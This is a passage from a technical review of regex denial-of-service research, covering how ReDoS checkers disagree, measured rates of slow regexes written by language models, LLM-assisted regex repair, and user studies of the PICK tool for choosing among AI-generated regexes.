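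A limit on input length can also give a false sense of security. *PUFFERDOS* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that cuts its input to 1,000 characters before matching. An existing method produced a 500,000-character string that delayed the regex for about ten seconds when the regex was tested alone, but the string failed against the program. A better-constructed string that fit within the limit still worked.

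Finally, the attacker has to control the input. A regex that only reads a configuration file on the server is safe from outsiders however slow it is. Of the 35 papers that Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed, only seven considered whether input could reach the regex in a whole application. One of the seven, *Static Detection of DoS Vulnerabilities in Programs that use Regular Expressions* (Wüstholz, Olivo and colleagues, 2017), combines a check of the regex with an analysis of the program around it. Its tool found 41 exploitable vulnerabilities in Java web applications.

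The evidence on real attacks is contradictory. Slow regexes took down Stack Overflow for 34 minutes in 2016 and Cloudflare for 27 minutes in 2019, but neither outage involved an attacker, and Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public account of a ReDoS attack. Mahassadi and colleagues, however, found 277 of 286 reported ReDoS vulnerabilities on a list of exploited vulnerabilities that they had compiled earlier, mainly from industry data. None of the ReDoS vulnerabilities they collected appears in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. One list is not enough to show that attackers exploit nearly all reported ReDoS vulnerabilities.

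A regex that a model writes for a benchmark isn't part of a program, so a checker can show only whether the regex is slow on some engine, not whether anyone could exploit it.

### Static, dynamic and hybrid checkers

A static checker analyzes only the regex, without running it. The simplest checkers apply a rule of thumb, such as "no repetition inside a repetition", which wrongly flags `^(a+b)+$` and misses `^a*a*$`. More careful ones build an automaton and test it for ambiguity. At best, they prove properties of a model of the engine, and they flag safe regexes and miss vulnerable ones when the real engine behaves differently or the regex uses a feature the model leaves out.

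A dynamic checker takes a regex and an engine and searches for a string that makes the engine slow. ReScue, for example, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters strings and keeps the ones that make the engine take the most steps. Finding a slow string proves that the regex is vulnerable on that engine. If the search fails, the regex may still be vulnerable, because the checker may never have tried a string with the right beginning or ending.

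A hybrid checker uses static analysis to find a suspicious part of the regex and construct an attack string, then runs the string to confirm the vulnerability. Running the string removes most false alarms, but the checker still misses any regex that its static analysis doesn't flag. For the textbook regex `^(a+)+b`, ReDoSHunter reports a nested quantifier and exponential growth in matching time, and prints an attack string of 33 a's and a space, with a running time of 1,016 milliseconds. Liu, Zhang and Meng's *REVEALER* (2021) describes a hybrid checker that found all 237 vulnerabilities that three earlier tools had found between them in 29,088 regexes, and another 213 that all three had missed.

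Wang and colleagues compared ten checkers on 353,012 regexes, most of them from public Python, Java and C# projects. Precision is the share of a checker's flags that are right, and recall is the share of all slow regexes that it flags:

| Checker | Type | Precision | Recall | Average time per regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regexploit | static | 96.5% | 0.5% | 0.0007 s |
| RXXR2 | static | 93.4% | 0.9% | 0.3 s |
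| NFAA | static | 93.3% | 2.2% | 1.5 s |
| Rexploiter | static | 71.6% | 4.9% | 0.6 s |
| safe-regex | static | 38.3% | 7.7% | 0.5 s |
| ReScue | dynamic | 100% | 0.6% | 3.6 s |
| Regulator | dynamic | 100% | 15.1% | 336 s |
| Revealer | hybrid | 100% | 2.7% | 1.4 s |
| ReDoSHunter | hybrid | 100% | 25.0% | 1.6 s |
| RENGAR | hybrid | 100% | 100% | 0.6 s |

The precision figures fit the descriptions above, but the recall figures are harder to interpret. Nobody can inspect 353,012 regexes by hand, so Wang and colleagues counted a regex as slow only if at least one of the ten checkers flagged it and an attack string or a manual check confirmed it. They counted a slow regex that all ten missed as harmless, so RENGAR's perfect recall means only that it found every confirmed slow regex that the other nine found.

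A detector's measured recall can depend heavily on what it is compared with. In 2021, Li, Chen and colleagues reported 100% precision and 100% recall for ReDoSHunter on 37,651 regexes. Two years later, in a comparison with a newer checker that used broader patterns, its recall was 25%.

RENGAR's total is also open to question. It classed 175,850 regexes, almost exactly half of the collection, as slow because each had an attack string that took at least 100,000 matching steps. For polynomial cases, the repeated part of the string was 15,000 characters long. A linear match that took seven steps per character would also pass 100,000, so the step count alone can't establish that the growth is quadratic without RENGAR's static analysis.

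Other studies use different thresholds. Those in the papers that Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed ranged from 10,000 to ten billion steps, or from one to 100 seconds. The choice hardly matters for exponential regexes. `^(a+)+$` reaches 100,000 attempts with 17 a's and ten billion with 34. But `^a*a*$` needs 446 a's to reach 100,000 attempts and about 141,000 to reach ten billion, so a quadratic regex can count as slow in one study and harmless in another.

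### Five checkers on the same regexes

Mahassadi and colleagues ran five checkers on 2,853 regexes from RegExLib and on two sets of regexes from software with a reported ReDoS vulnerability, one taken from the code before the fix and one from the code after it. These two sets contain every regex in the affected code, including many unrelated to the vulnerability. Saferegex, in the table below, is a different tool from safe-regex.

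| Checker | Type | RegExLib (2,853) | Vulnerable code (323) | Patched code (330) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saferegex | static | 608 | 62 | 41 |
| RAT | static | 74 | 3 | 0 |
| ReScue | dynamic | 211, plus 680 timeouts | 27, plus 120 timeouts | 10, plus 125 timeouts |
| Revealer | hybrid | 198 | 24 | 7 |
| ReDoSHunter | hybrid | up to 517 | up to 139 | up to 105 |

The paper reports ReDoSHunter's results by pattern, and one regex can fit several patterns, so ReDoSHunter's figures are upper limits on how many regexes it flagged. Polynomial overlapping adjacency, the `^a*a*$` pattern, was the most common in all three sets.

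Together, the five checkers flagged 1,411 regexes, but 1,051 of these (74%) were flagged by only one checker. All five checkers agreed on only five regexes, which were fairly simple and had overlapping repetitions. Mahassadi and colleagues suspect that many of Saferegex's flags are false alarms, and that ReDoSHunter is often the only checker to flag a regex because it covers patterns the others don't. But RAT, which its developer designed to avoid false alarms, also flagged regexes that no other checker did. Neither RAT nor Saferegex flagged the regex behind a vulnerability reported in 2018, although its repetitions plainly overlap.

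To get a single verdict, they propose a combined rule, which counts a regex as vulnerable if any of these conditions holds:

- ReDoSHunter and Revealer both flag it.
- At least two of ReScue, RAT and Saferegex flag it.
- A dynamic checker flags it or times out, and a static checker flags it.

The researchers chose the rule after examining a sample of regexes by hand, and they don't report how often it is right. The last condition is the weakest because a ReScue timeout and a Saferegex flag are enough to meet it, and they say either may be a false alarm.

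The paper states that the rule flags 25.51% of all the regexes, but its tables show 440 flagged regexes from RegExLib, 61 from vulnerable code and either 34 or 36 from patched code, which is about 15% of 3,506. The paper also states that at least one checker flagged 15% of RegExLib, but Saferegex alone flagged 21%, so the 15% must be the figure for the combined rule.

The rule flagged 19% of the regexes from vulnerable code and about 10% of those from patched code. This drop is consistent with the rule detecting real problems and the patches fixing some of them.

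Mahassadi and colleagues then used the combined rule to test RegexScalpel, which rewrites slow regexes. Its developers had reported a success rate of 98.88% on known slow regexes. RegexScalpel produced repairs for all 36 flagged regexes from patched code, but the rule still flagged 17 of the repaired versions. Some repairs also change which strings a regex matches, for example by limiting a repetition to 500.

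### How far a slow regex has a right answer

The strongest evidence that a regex is open to denial of service is a slow run on a named version of a named engine. Anyone can try the input themselves, as with a distinguishing string. But a single slow run shows only that the match took longer than some threshold. Runs at several input lengths show how the time grows, which separates a quadratic regex from one that is just slow per character.

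A warning from a static checker is weaker evidence, because its reliability depends on how closely the checker's model matches the regex engine. A timeout is weaker still, since it may mean only that the checker was slow. On RegExLib, ReScue timed out more than three times as often as it found an attack string.

A clean result from a checker usually doesn't prove that a regex is safe. It does so only if the checker is sound and complete for the class of regex in question, meaning that it flags every slow regex in that class and no others. Such a checker is possible for exponential time in classical regexes, given a fixed model of the engine, but its guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of slow regex. RXXR2, for example, looks only for exponential cases, so it can't provide assurance about `^a*a*$`. Similarly, a checker that relies on ambiguity alone can't provide assurance about `(a*)\1b`.

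A count of confirmed slow runs is therefore a lower bound on the number of slow regexes for that engine and threshold. Static analysis can flag safe regexes and miss slow ones, so its count may be too high or too low.

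## How often AI-written regexes are open to denial of service

Published estimates of how often OpenAI's chat models write regexes open to ReDoS range from 0.2% to 47%. The estimates cover nearly the same models, so most of the range comes from the choice of checker and tasks. All of them are for models used in 2023 and 2024.

### Measuring vulnerability with vulnerable@k

Siddiq and colleagues introduced vulnerable@k as the security counterpart of pass@k. It estimates the chance that a ReDoS checker flags at least one of k generated regexes, so lower is better. It uses the pass@k formula, but c is the number of flagged regexes instead of the number that passed.

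For k = 1, the score is the share of regexes the checker flags. If it flags one of ten regexes for a task, vulnerable@1 is 0.1 for that task and vulnerable@10 is 1. Vulnerable@1 is the risk for a developer who uses the model's first answer, while vulnerable@10 is the chance that a batch of ten contains at least one slow regex.

The first of the two 2024 papers ran two checkers, ReScue and ReDoSHunter, on the same regexes. These are the results for the original prompts at a temperature of 0.8:

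| Model | Flagged by ReScue | Flagged by ReDoSHunter | vulnerable@10 (ReDoSHunter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on KB13 | 0.17% | 44.02% | 84.78% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.16% | 6.25% | 38.45% |
| Text-DaVinci-003 | 0.54% | 3.64% | 11.68% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (June 2023) | 0.28% | 3.50% | 9.84% |

Of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 7,620 regexes, ReDoSHunter flagged about 267 (3.50%) and ReScue about 21. T5 is among the best models by ReScue's count, where Text-DaVinci-003 is the worst, but it is by far the worst by ReDoSHunter's. ReDoSHunter's higher figures are probably closer to the truth, since ReScue detects a slow regex only if its search happens to find a string that makes it slow. Even ReDoSHunter missed three quarters of the slow regexes in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so 3.50% could be too low.

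Python could not compile 62.68% of T5's regexes, and ReDoSHunter flagged 44.02% of the full set as vulnerable. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 6.7% of T5's regexes were flagged even though they could not run in Python. A fairer rate would count only regexes that compile, which would raise GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate to at most 4.0%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's 267 flagged regexes come from only 75 of the 762 tasks, an average of 3.6 per task, while Phi-1.5's 476 come from 293 tasks. Some requests evidently lead GPT-3.5-Turbo to write slow patterns repeatedly, so asking it for another answer is less likely to help.

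### Temperature

In the second paper, Siddiq and colleagues used ReDoSHunter at six temperatures. These are the results for the original prompts:

| Temperature | Phi-1.5: vulnerable@1 | vulnerable@10 | GPT-3.5-Turbo: vulnerable@1 | vulnerable@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 16.4% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.4 | 4.7% | 25.6% | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36.5% | 3.3% | 12.6% |
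| 0.8 | 7.7% | 42.8% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| 1.0 | 9.3% | 49.9% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

Vulnerable@10 rises steeply with temperature largely because the answers vary more, so each new one is another chance to write a slow regex. The risk from a single answer (vulnerable@1) more than doubled for Phi-1.5, rose modestly for GPT-3.5-Turbo and fell slightly for T5, from 33.9% to 31.5%. Refined prompts barely changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's vulnerable@1, which averaged 3.3% with them and 3.2% without.

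For GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature 0.8, vulnerable@10 is 9.84% (75 tasks) in the first paper and 14.0% (about 107 tasks) in the second. The model's correctness scores are almost identical in both, which suggests that the researchers scored the same answers twice. If so, the same checker produced different results for the same regexes. Neither paper explains the difference, but a different time limit or version of ReDoSHunter could account for it.

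### Polynomial and exponential cases

Most of the flagged regexes have the milder, polynomial slowdown. Siddiq and colleagues classified the syntax of 714 of them by hand and found that 695 were polynomial and 19 were exponential.

That ratio mainly describes T5, which wrote 74% of the 28,086 flagged regexes from which the sample was drawn. In ReDoSHunter's labels for the full set, exponential patterns account for 0.4% of T5's flagged regexes, 6.6% of Phi-1.5's and 18% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best of the three models, wrote the fewest flagged regexes, but a larger share of them were exponential, which an attacker can exploit with a few dozen characters.

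Siddiq and colleagues also ran ReDoSHunter on human-written regexes from known vulnerabilities, and 13% of the labels it assigned were exponential. They used a Mann–Whitney test to compare the mix of patterns in these regexes with the mix in the models' regexes. They usually found no significant difference and concluded that models may write slow regexes similar to people's. The test is weak evidence for this because it had only five counts on each side and could easily miss a real difference. The percentages for GPT-3.5-Turbo are better evidence that slow regexes from models and people are similar.

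### Regexes that pass every test and are still flagged

With refined prompts at temperature 0, 2,730 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's regexes passed all their tests, and ReDoSHunter flagged 100 of them as vulnerable. The ten answers to each task got the same verdict at that temperature, so these figures represent 10 flagged tasks out of 273.

Across all temperatures and both kinds of prompt, ReDoSHunter flagged between 1.6% and 4.6% of the GPT-3.5-Turbo regexes that passed their tests. It flagged about the same share of all the model's regexes, so passing the tests did not indicate that a regex was safe. It also flagged every T5 regex that passed, but at most ten passed in any setting.

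Models may have copied some of these regexes from ones people wrote. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced slightly more exact copies of the RegExLib regex than answers that passed the tests. A slow regex copied from RegExLib is still a problem for the developer who uses it, but it is little evidence of how the model writes its own regexes.

### Regexes from real ChatGPT conversations

Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode*, studied code that ChatGPT wrote for real users. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and extracted 1,203 regexes from the code. They then ran four checkers:

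| Checker | Regexes flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saferegex | 568 | 47% |
| ReDoSHunter | 268 | 22% |
| ReScue | 26, plus 375 timeouts | 2%, plus 31% |
| Revealer | 16 | 1% |
| The paper's total | 354 | 29% |

The paper concludes that about a third of the regexes are susceptible. But the total of 354 is smaller than Saferegex's count alone, so it can't be the number that at least one checker flagged. The paper doesn't state what rule it used, and its results for individual languages show that no rule based only on these verdicts could work:

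- For C#, the total is 27. ReDoSHunter, ReScue and Revealer produced at most ten flags and timeouts between them, so at least 17 of the 27 must have counted because of Saferegex alone.
- For Java, Saferegex flagged 160 regexes, and the other checkers produced at most 60 flags and timeouts. Saferegex alone must therefore have flagged at least 100. A rule that accepts its word for C# would count all of these, but the total for Java is 47.

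Mahassadi and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later proposed a combined rule, but it doesn't fit either, since it could count at most ten of the C# regexes. The mismatch may arise because the totals leave out repeated regexes while the other columns include them. The table also has smaller errors, as its language rows add up to 1,193 regexes and 349 vulnerable ones, not 1,203 and 354. It is therefore better to ignore the 29% figure and use the counts for each checker.

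The 22% that ReDoSHunter flagged is more than six times the 3.50% it flagged in Siddiq and colleagues' study. The choice of model can't explain much of that difference. Siddiq and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also produced 44% of the WildChat conversations that contain code, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues found largely consistent results across versions.

The tasks are a more likely cause. Library entries mostly describe a fixed format, such as a date, while programs often use regexes to search long text, which needs open-ended repetition. The programming language also mattered. ReDoSHunter flagged 29% of the Python regexes but 10% of the rest. Users often ask for several versions of the same program, so one slow regex may appear many times. Some regexes may also have come from code that users pasted in.

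Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that a flagged regex may be harmless in its program, for instance if no untrusted input reaches it. But ChatGPT did not help users judge this. It never warned that a regex was susceptible, and only two of the English-language conversations mentioned ReDoS at all, neither in connection with writing secure code.

### Whether people do better

A vulnerability rate for AI-written regexes means little without a human rate to compare it with, and reported human rates vary even more. Mahassadi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Davis, Coghlan and colleagues that found 1% of more than 400,000 regexes from Python modules vulnerable. Wang and colleagues' checker, RENGAR, classed half of its 353,012 regexes as slow. ChatGPT's 22% falls between these figures but can't be validly compared with either, because the checkers look for different patterns and set different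 thresholds for "slow".

Using ReDoSHunter's results alone removes part of the problem:

| Regexes | Written by | Flagged by ReDoSHunter |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 762 RegExLib tasks | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.5% |
| Code in WildChat conversations | ChatGPT | 22% |
| 2,853 RegExLib entries | people | 10% to 18% |
| 353,012 regexes, mostly from public projects | people | about 12% |

The RegExLib figure is a range because Mahassadi and colleagues counted flags by pattern. The last figure follows from the recall that Wang and colleagues reported for ReDoSHunter.

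On this evidence, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote safer regexes than the library's contributors when given the library's own descriptions. ReScue also flagged a larger share of the library's entries (7.4%) than of the model's answers (0.28%). But the filtering that produced the 762 tasks may have removed many of the slow entries, and the studies may also have run the checkers with different settings. The WildChat result suggests the opposite, but we have no human-written regexes for the same requests to compare it with.

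The obvious test would be to run the same checker, with the same settings, on both the model's answer and the reference regex for each of the 762 tasks. Siddiq and colleagues had what they needed to do this but reported results only for the models' answers.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to measure how often models released in 2025 or 2026 write regexes that are open to ReDoS. Çakar and colleagues tested o3-mini, but they measured accuracy, similarity and how long the model took to produce a regex, not how long the regex took to run. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave 1,126 of the WildChat prompts to five newer models, including gpt-oss-120b, but checked the code with a general security scanner, OpenGrep, instead of the ReDoS checkers. The rates from 2023 are a poor guide to current models because these may have learned to avoid nested repetition but may also write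 longer and more complicated patterns.

*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) gives some evidence of a related fault, in which AI-written web applications use whatever a user types in a search box as a regex. An attacker can then supply the slow regex as well as the input. In the paper's test, matching took 0.2 seconds on an input of length 25 and 6.7 seconds at length 30, so the time roughly doubled with each extra character. The model had not written a slow regex itself, so a checker that only examines the regexes in the code would miss the fault.

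### Repairing slow regexes

Newer models have been tested on a different job, which is rewriting a slow regex so that it is fast and still matches the same strings. Sung, Hahn and Han (2026), in *Repairing Regex Vulnerabilities via Localization-Guided Instructions*, divide the work between a rule-based program and a language model:

1. The program uses the rules of an older repair tool, RegexScalpel, to find the part of the regex that causes the slowness. In `(\w+\d+)\.(\d+)*`, for example, it points to `\w+\d+`, whose two halves overlap, and to `(\d+)*`, which has nested repetition.
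2. The prompt gives the model the regex, the suspect parts and five worked examples of repairs, with the reasoning behind each.
3. The model writes a new version of the whole regex.
4. ReDoSHunter checks the result, with a limit of one minute.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 regexes from open-source projects, all of which ReDoSHunter had flagged as vulnerable. RegexScalpel could repair half of them so that ReDoSHunter no longer flagged them. The researchers chose the regexes to produce this even split, so RegexScalpel's 50% in the table below doesn't show how often it succeeds in general.

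| Method | No longer flagged | Counted as repaired | Average similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegexScalpel alone | 50.0% | 43.6% | 78.7% |
| With GPT-5 | 55.7% | 49.2% | 89.8% |
| With Qwen3-8B | 58.6% | 51.0% | 83.0% |
| With Phi-4 | 66.6% | 59.0% | 84.2% |

The models' scores appear to include RegexScalpel's successes. The paper describes its results as incorporating both the models and RegexScalpel, and all 36 combinations of model and prompt scored at least RegexScalpel's 43.6%, although Phi-4 alone repaired only 32.9%. If the scores do include RegexScalpel's successes, GPT-5 repaired about 56 (10%) of the 564 regexes that RegexScalpel had not, and Phi-4 repaired about 154 (27%).

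Localization, which points the model to the fault, helps Phi-4 and GPT-5 very little. When Sung and colleagues removed only localization from their full system, Phi-4's score fell from 59.0% to 57.8% and GPT-5's from 49.2% to 48.3%. Qwen3-8B's fell more, from 51.0% to 46.6%. They call localization essential because Phi-4 scored 32.9% alone and 59.0% in the full system, but the full system also added the worked examples and, apparently, RegexScalpel's repairs.

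### When a repair changes the language

The researchers estimated how similar each repaired regex was to the original by generating 100 strings from each. The similarity score is the number of these strings that both regexes match, divided by the number that at least one matches. They did not check equivalence exactly, because exact comparison is hard in general and impossible for some extended regexes.

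A repair counted as successful if it compiled, ReDoSHunter didn't flag it, and its similarity was above zero. A single shared string is enough for a similarity above zero, so `^a$` would count as a successful repair of `^(a+)+$` because both accept "a". The repair rates are therefore upper limits on how often the system produced a regex that was both unflagged and equivalent.

Several repairs that the paper prints as successes are wrong in this sense. One original regex finds the line numbers in a git diff, a listing of changes to a file:

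```
@@ \-(\d+),?(\d+)? \+(\d+),?(\d+)? @@
```

The repair replaces the first pair of numbers with `\d{1,3}(?:,\d{2})?`. This pattern requires exactly two digits after the comma, so it rejects "@@ -12,7 +12,7 @@", an ordinary header. It also rejects headers for changes after line 999. Sung and colleagues nevertheless praise the model for recognizing the format and limiting the numbers to a plausible range. Another repair stops a link regex from allowing `<` in the link text, so the regex no longer finds links with bold text.

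Repairs can also make a regex accept too much or too little. The regex `^\n*(.*?)\s*$` rejects text with a line break between two words. Qwen3-8B changed it to `^\n*[\s\S]*\s*$`, which can't be slow to reject a string because it accepts every string. RegexScalpel added `(?!.*?)` to the front of another regex, which then matched nothing because no string can meet that condition.

Such a repair replaces a slow regex with a wrong one, which may be worse. A slow regex does harm only when it receives a long or malicious input, while one that rejects valid input fails in ordinary use. If the regex is a security filter, a repair that accepts too much could let an attack through. A ReDoS checker can't detect either error, and testing a few sample strings may miss them too. Many repairs replace `*` with a limit such as `{0,1000}`, and a random sample is unlikely to include a string long enough to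 show the difference.

For classical regexes, software could instead check exactly whether a repair is equivalent to the original and discard it if it isn't. Changing `(?:a+)+` to `a+`, the example in the paper's prompt, would pass. A fast equivalent always exists for a classical regex, because its DFA can be converted back into a regex that leaves the engine no ambiguous choices. But Sung and colleagues point out that the result can be doubly exponential in size, and developers already struggle to read regexes of normal length.

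## How well people and AI models spot a faulty regex

A repair that changes what a regex accepts does little harm if somebody notices in time. To notice the change, a person has to judge the whole regex, which is much harder than deciding whether it accepts one given string. A person can check "aab" against `^a+$` by following three characters, but checking whether `^a+$` meets a request requires them to think of strings on which it might go wrong, out of infinitely many.

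### People reading and writing regexes

How well people understand a regex depends partly on its notation. Shape of Code's *An experiment involving matching regular expressions* (2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which 180 Mechanical Turk workers passed a short screening test and then worked with 42 pairs of equivalent regexes that looked different. People often understood a range such as `[0-9]` better than a shorthand such as `\d`. An overseer may therefore catch a fault in one version of a regex and miss the same fault in another, even though an equivalence check would give the same result for both.

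Bai, Clee and colleagues report in *Exploring Tools and Strategies Used During Regular Expression Composition Tasks* that developers can accurately tell whether a string matches a regex, but that researchers know less about how developers compose one. They had 29 students write regexes that had to pass unit tests (small automatic checks). Because the tests checked the regexes, the study shows how people work towards a regex that passes, not whether they would notice an error the tests miss.

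Faults that affect only speed are even harder to notice, because the regex still gives the right answers. Developers also have to know that such faults exist, and the survey that Siddiq and colleagues cite suggests that most don't know this.

Hassan, Aamir and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Developers' Understanding of Regex Denial of Service Tools through Anti-Patterns*, tested whether rules of thumb help developers recognize infinitely ambiguous regexes. Infinite ambiguity is the property behind slow backtracking. Twenty developers, none of them regex experts, wrote regexes for five short tasks. They then judged each of their own regexes for infinite ambiguity twice, once with three older rules and once with new rules that the researchers had derived from theorems about ambiguity. One of the older rules warns against any repetition inside a repetition. Half the developers used the older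 rules first.

| Typical regex for the task | Ambiguous without limit? | Correct with older rules | Correct with new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| `b+c` | no | 100% | 100% |
| `(b+c)+` | no | 5% | 100% |
| `(a\|b)+(ab)+` | yes | 20% | 100% |
| `(a\|b\|ab)+` | yes | 25% | 100% |
| `a+b?a+` | yes | 100% | 100% |

Assuming everyone wrote the typical regex, developers using the older rules flagged about 48% of both the ambiguous and the harmless regexes, so their verdicts were no better than chance. With the new rules, they flagged every ambiguous regex and no harmless ones.

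The contrast is smaller than it looks because Hassan and colleagues chose the three middle tasks expecting the older rules to fail there, and the developers mostly went wrong where the rules did. The experiment had no group without rules, so it doesn't measure what people notice unaided, but it does show that they can apply a good rule by hand to regexes of 6 to 11 characters. When software applied both sets of rules to 209,188 regexes from real projects, the older rules found 87% of the ambiguous ones, but half of the regexes they flagged were harmless. The new rules found 99% and flagged no harmless ones.

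In another experiment, nine developers looked at vulnerable regexes from their own published code, along with the output of an automatic detector. Their median rating of how well they understood the problem was "very weakly". It rose to "strongly" once they also had the new rules. These are self-ratings, and the rise may partly reflect extra time with the regex, since everyone saw the rules last. Still, the low first rating suggests that developers may be unable to check even a correct warning.

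### PICK

People judge strings better than they judge regexes, and Prasad and colleagues built a tool around that difference. PICK, short for Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout, is available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. It works like this:

1. The user describes the regex in English, and a language model writes several candidates, usually about four.
2. Software checks the candidates for equivalence and groups those that accept the same strings.
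3. It computes how the remaining languages differ and shows the user two strings, chosen where possible to separate the candidates.
4. The user accepts or rejects each string, or answers "unsure", which changes nothing.
5. The software turns each answer into votes on all the candidates and removes any candidate with two downvotes.
6. It repeats the process until one candidate with at least one upvote is left, or none is.

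When the user accepts a string, every candidate that matches it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. When the user rejects a string, every candidate that matches it gets a downvote, but the others don't get an upvote. Otherwise a candidate could win only because the user had rejected every string the other candidates match.

Prasad and colleagues walk through a run for Unix file paths, with four candidates, R1 to R4. The table shows which candidates match each string and what the user's answer does to them:

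| String | User's answer | Candidates that match | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | accept | R1 and R4 | R2 and R3 get a first downvote |
| `../a/` | accept | R2 and R4 | R1 gets a first downvote; R3 gets a second and is out |
| `/a` | accept | R1 and R4 | R2 gets a second downvote and is out |
| `//` | reject | R1 | R1 gets a second downvote and is out |

After four answers, only R4 is left, with three upvotes and no downvotes, and the user has not had to read a regex. Removing a candidate after a single downvote would have left R4 alone after two strings, but any wrong answer would then have eliminated the correct regex. Under the rule used here, if the user had wrongly rejected `../a/`, R4 would have received one downvote and remained a candidate.

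In pilot studies, one downvote was enough to eliminate a candidate, and many participants eliminated every candidate. The researchers raised the threshold to two, which cut the share of participants who eliminated them all by 27% on average. Two downvotes are impossible for some pairs, such as `a*` and `a+`, which differ only on the empty string. For these pairs, PICK lowers the threshold to the number of strings that separate them.

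A string that distinguishes two regexes can still fail to help a person choose between them. For example, "10-10-2012" may distinguish two candidate date regexes, but a person can't tell which 10 is the day. PICK therefore also uses the language model to generate strings, which may produce a clearer example such as "22-04-2012", where 22 can only be the day. A string like this would have immediately shown that GPT-5's shorter date regex was wrong.

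R4 survived but could still be wrong, because many other regexes would also fit the four strings and PICK can only choose among the candidates it has. If the user eliminates them all, PICK lets the user revise the description and applies the earlier answers to the new candidates.

### The regex study

To test PICK, Prasad and colleagues used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit people with experience of programming and regexes. They assigned 50 people to each of three groups. The control group saw the list of candidates and, without trying any strings, either picked one or answered that none was right or that they were unsure. The other two groups used PICK, one with the list on screen and one without it.

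Everyone worked on the same four problems. For three of them the list included a correct regex. For Dates it did not, though participants didn't know this, and the right response was to reject every candidate. These are the shares of participants who got each problem right:

| Problem | Control | PICK with list | PICK without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| abWords: two or more letters, all a or b, with a b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
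| Times: valid 24-hour times, such as 09:30 | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates: valid dates in the form mm/dd/yyyy | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| VarNames: a letter or underscore, then any letters, digits or underscores | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The gains on abWords and Dates were large and statistically significant. On Times, only the group without the list did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.02). With twelve comparisons, one result at that level could be due to chance. Seeing the list made no significant difference to people using PICK.

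The control group scored 22% on abWords, close to the 20% expected from random choice among four candidates and "none". Of the 50, 19 chose the most popular answer, `((a|b)b)+`. It accepts only words of even length and so rejects "aba", although it looks right. The correct regex adds `(a|b)?` at the end.

On Dates, 32 of the 50 people in the control group accepted a faulty regex, 13 correctly answered that none was right, and five were unsure. Again, 19 people chose the same wrong answer, a long regex that lists the months in groups. It swaps the month lengths, allowing 31 days in April, June, September and November but only 30 in January and the other long months, so it accepts 04/31/2025 and rejects 01/31/2025. Nobody chose `\d{2}/\d{2}/\d{4}`, which plainly accepts nonsense such as 99/99/9999. People apparently found a regex with some calendar rules more convincing than one with none.

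Experience with regexes didn't help much. Thirteen people in the control group said they regularly used or wrote regexes, and none of them got both abWords and Dates right. Across all four problems, regular users averaged about 44% and everyone else about 39%.

PICK helped least on VarNames, possibly because one wrong candidate differs from the correct regex only on names made entirely of underscores. To separate the two, PICK has to show strings such as "_" and "__". The description allows these strings, but a participant may well feel that "__" is not a proper variable name, and rejecting it counts against the correct regex. Candidates that differ only slightly tend to differ on unusual strings like these, which are also the ones people judge least reliably.

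The control group couldn't test strings against a regex, as most developers can, so the study compares PICK with reading alone. PICK also made people work through examples, while someone in the control group could glance at the list and guess, so part of the gain may come from the extra effort. The researchers couldn't rule out that some participants consulted a language model, in which case the scores partly measure how well AI models check regexes.

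### Detection and false alarms in the PICK study

These percentages are not detection rates as defined earlier, because participants chose among several regexes instead of judging one. A wrong answer could mean either accepting a faulty regex or rejecting a correct one. The Dates problem comes closest, because every candidate was faulty. The control group detected the fault there 26% of the time, and the two PICK groups did so 70% and 66% of the time.

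A false alarm here means rejecting every candidate when one of them is right. The paper gives a single figure for the control group, 7 of 50 people (14%) on abWords. It gives none for people using PICK on regexes, but their accuracy scores set an upper limit, because anyone who raised a false alarm also got the problem wrong. Across the three problems with a correct candidate, false alarms make up at most 39% of the answers from the group with the list and 29% from the group without it. Both limits are well below the detection figures for Dates, so people using PICK did notice that the right answer was missing and weren't simply rejecting everything.

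They probably did reject too much, though. The pilot studies point that way, and so does a second study, on access-control policies.

### Access-control policies and temporal logic

PICK works for any formal language in which software can compute the differences between two expressions and produce examples of them. It works for access-control policies, which state who may do what to which data, if the software limits the number of people and files it considers. For these policies, the examples are requests instead of strings, such as a teaching assistant's request to grade a submitted assignment.

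Prasad and colleagues wrote three such problems. For each, a language model wrote a policy that they reviewed and took as correct. They then altered it to make one policy that permits more, one that permits less, and one that does some of both. The three conditions were the same as before, again with 50 people in each:

| Problem | Control | PICK with list | PICK without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
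| Student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both PICK groups did significantly better on the accounting policy, and the group with the list also did so on the grading policy. The differences on the last problem were not significant.

Every problem in this study had a correct candidate, so anyone who rejected every candidate raised a false alarm. Each PICK group was two to four times as likely to do this as the control group, in which only a few people did. Prasad and colleagues consider this an advantage because a PICK user who goes wrong often ends up with no policy, while a control user ends up with one that is subtly wrong. That preference is reasonable for a policy governing access to legal documents. However, the higher false alarm rate also means that PICK makes people stricter as well as more accurate, and a detection rate reported alone would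 not separate the two effects. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test it for significance.

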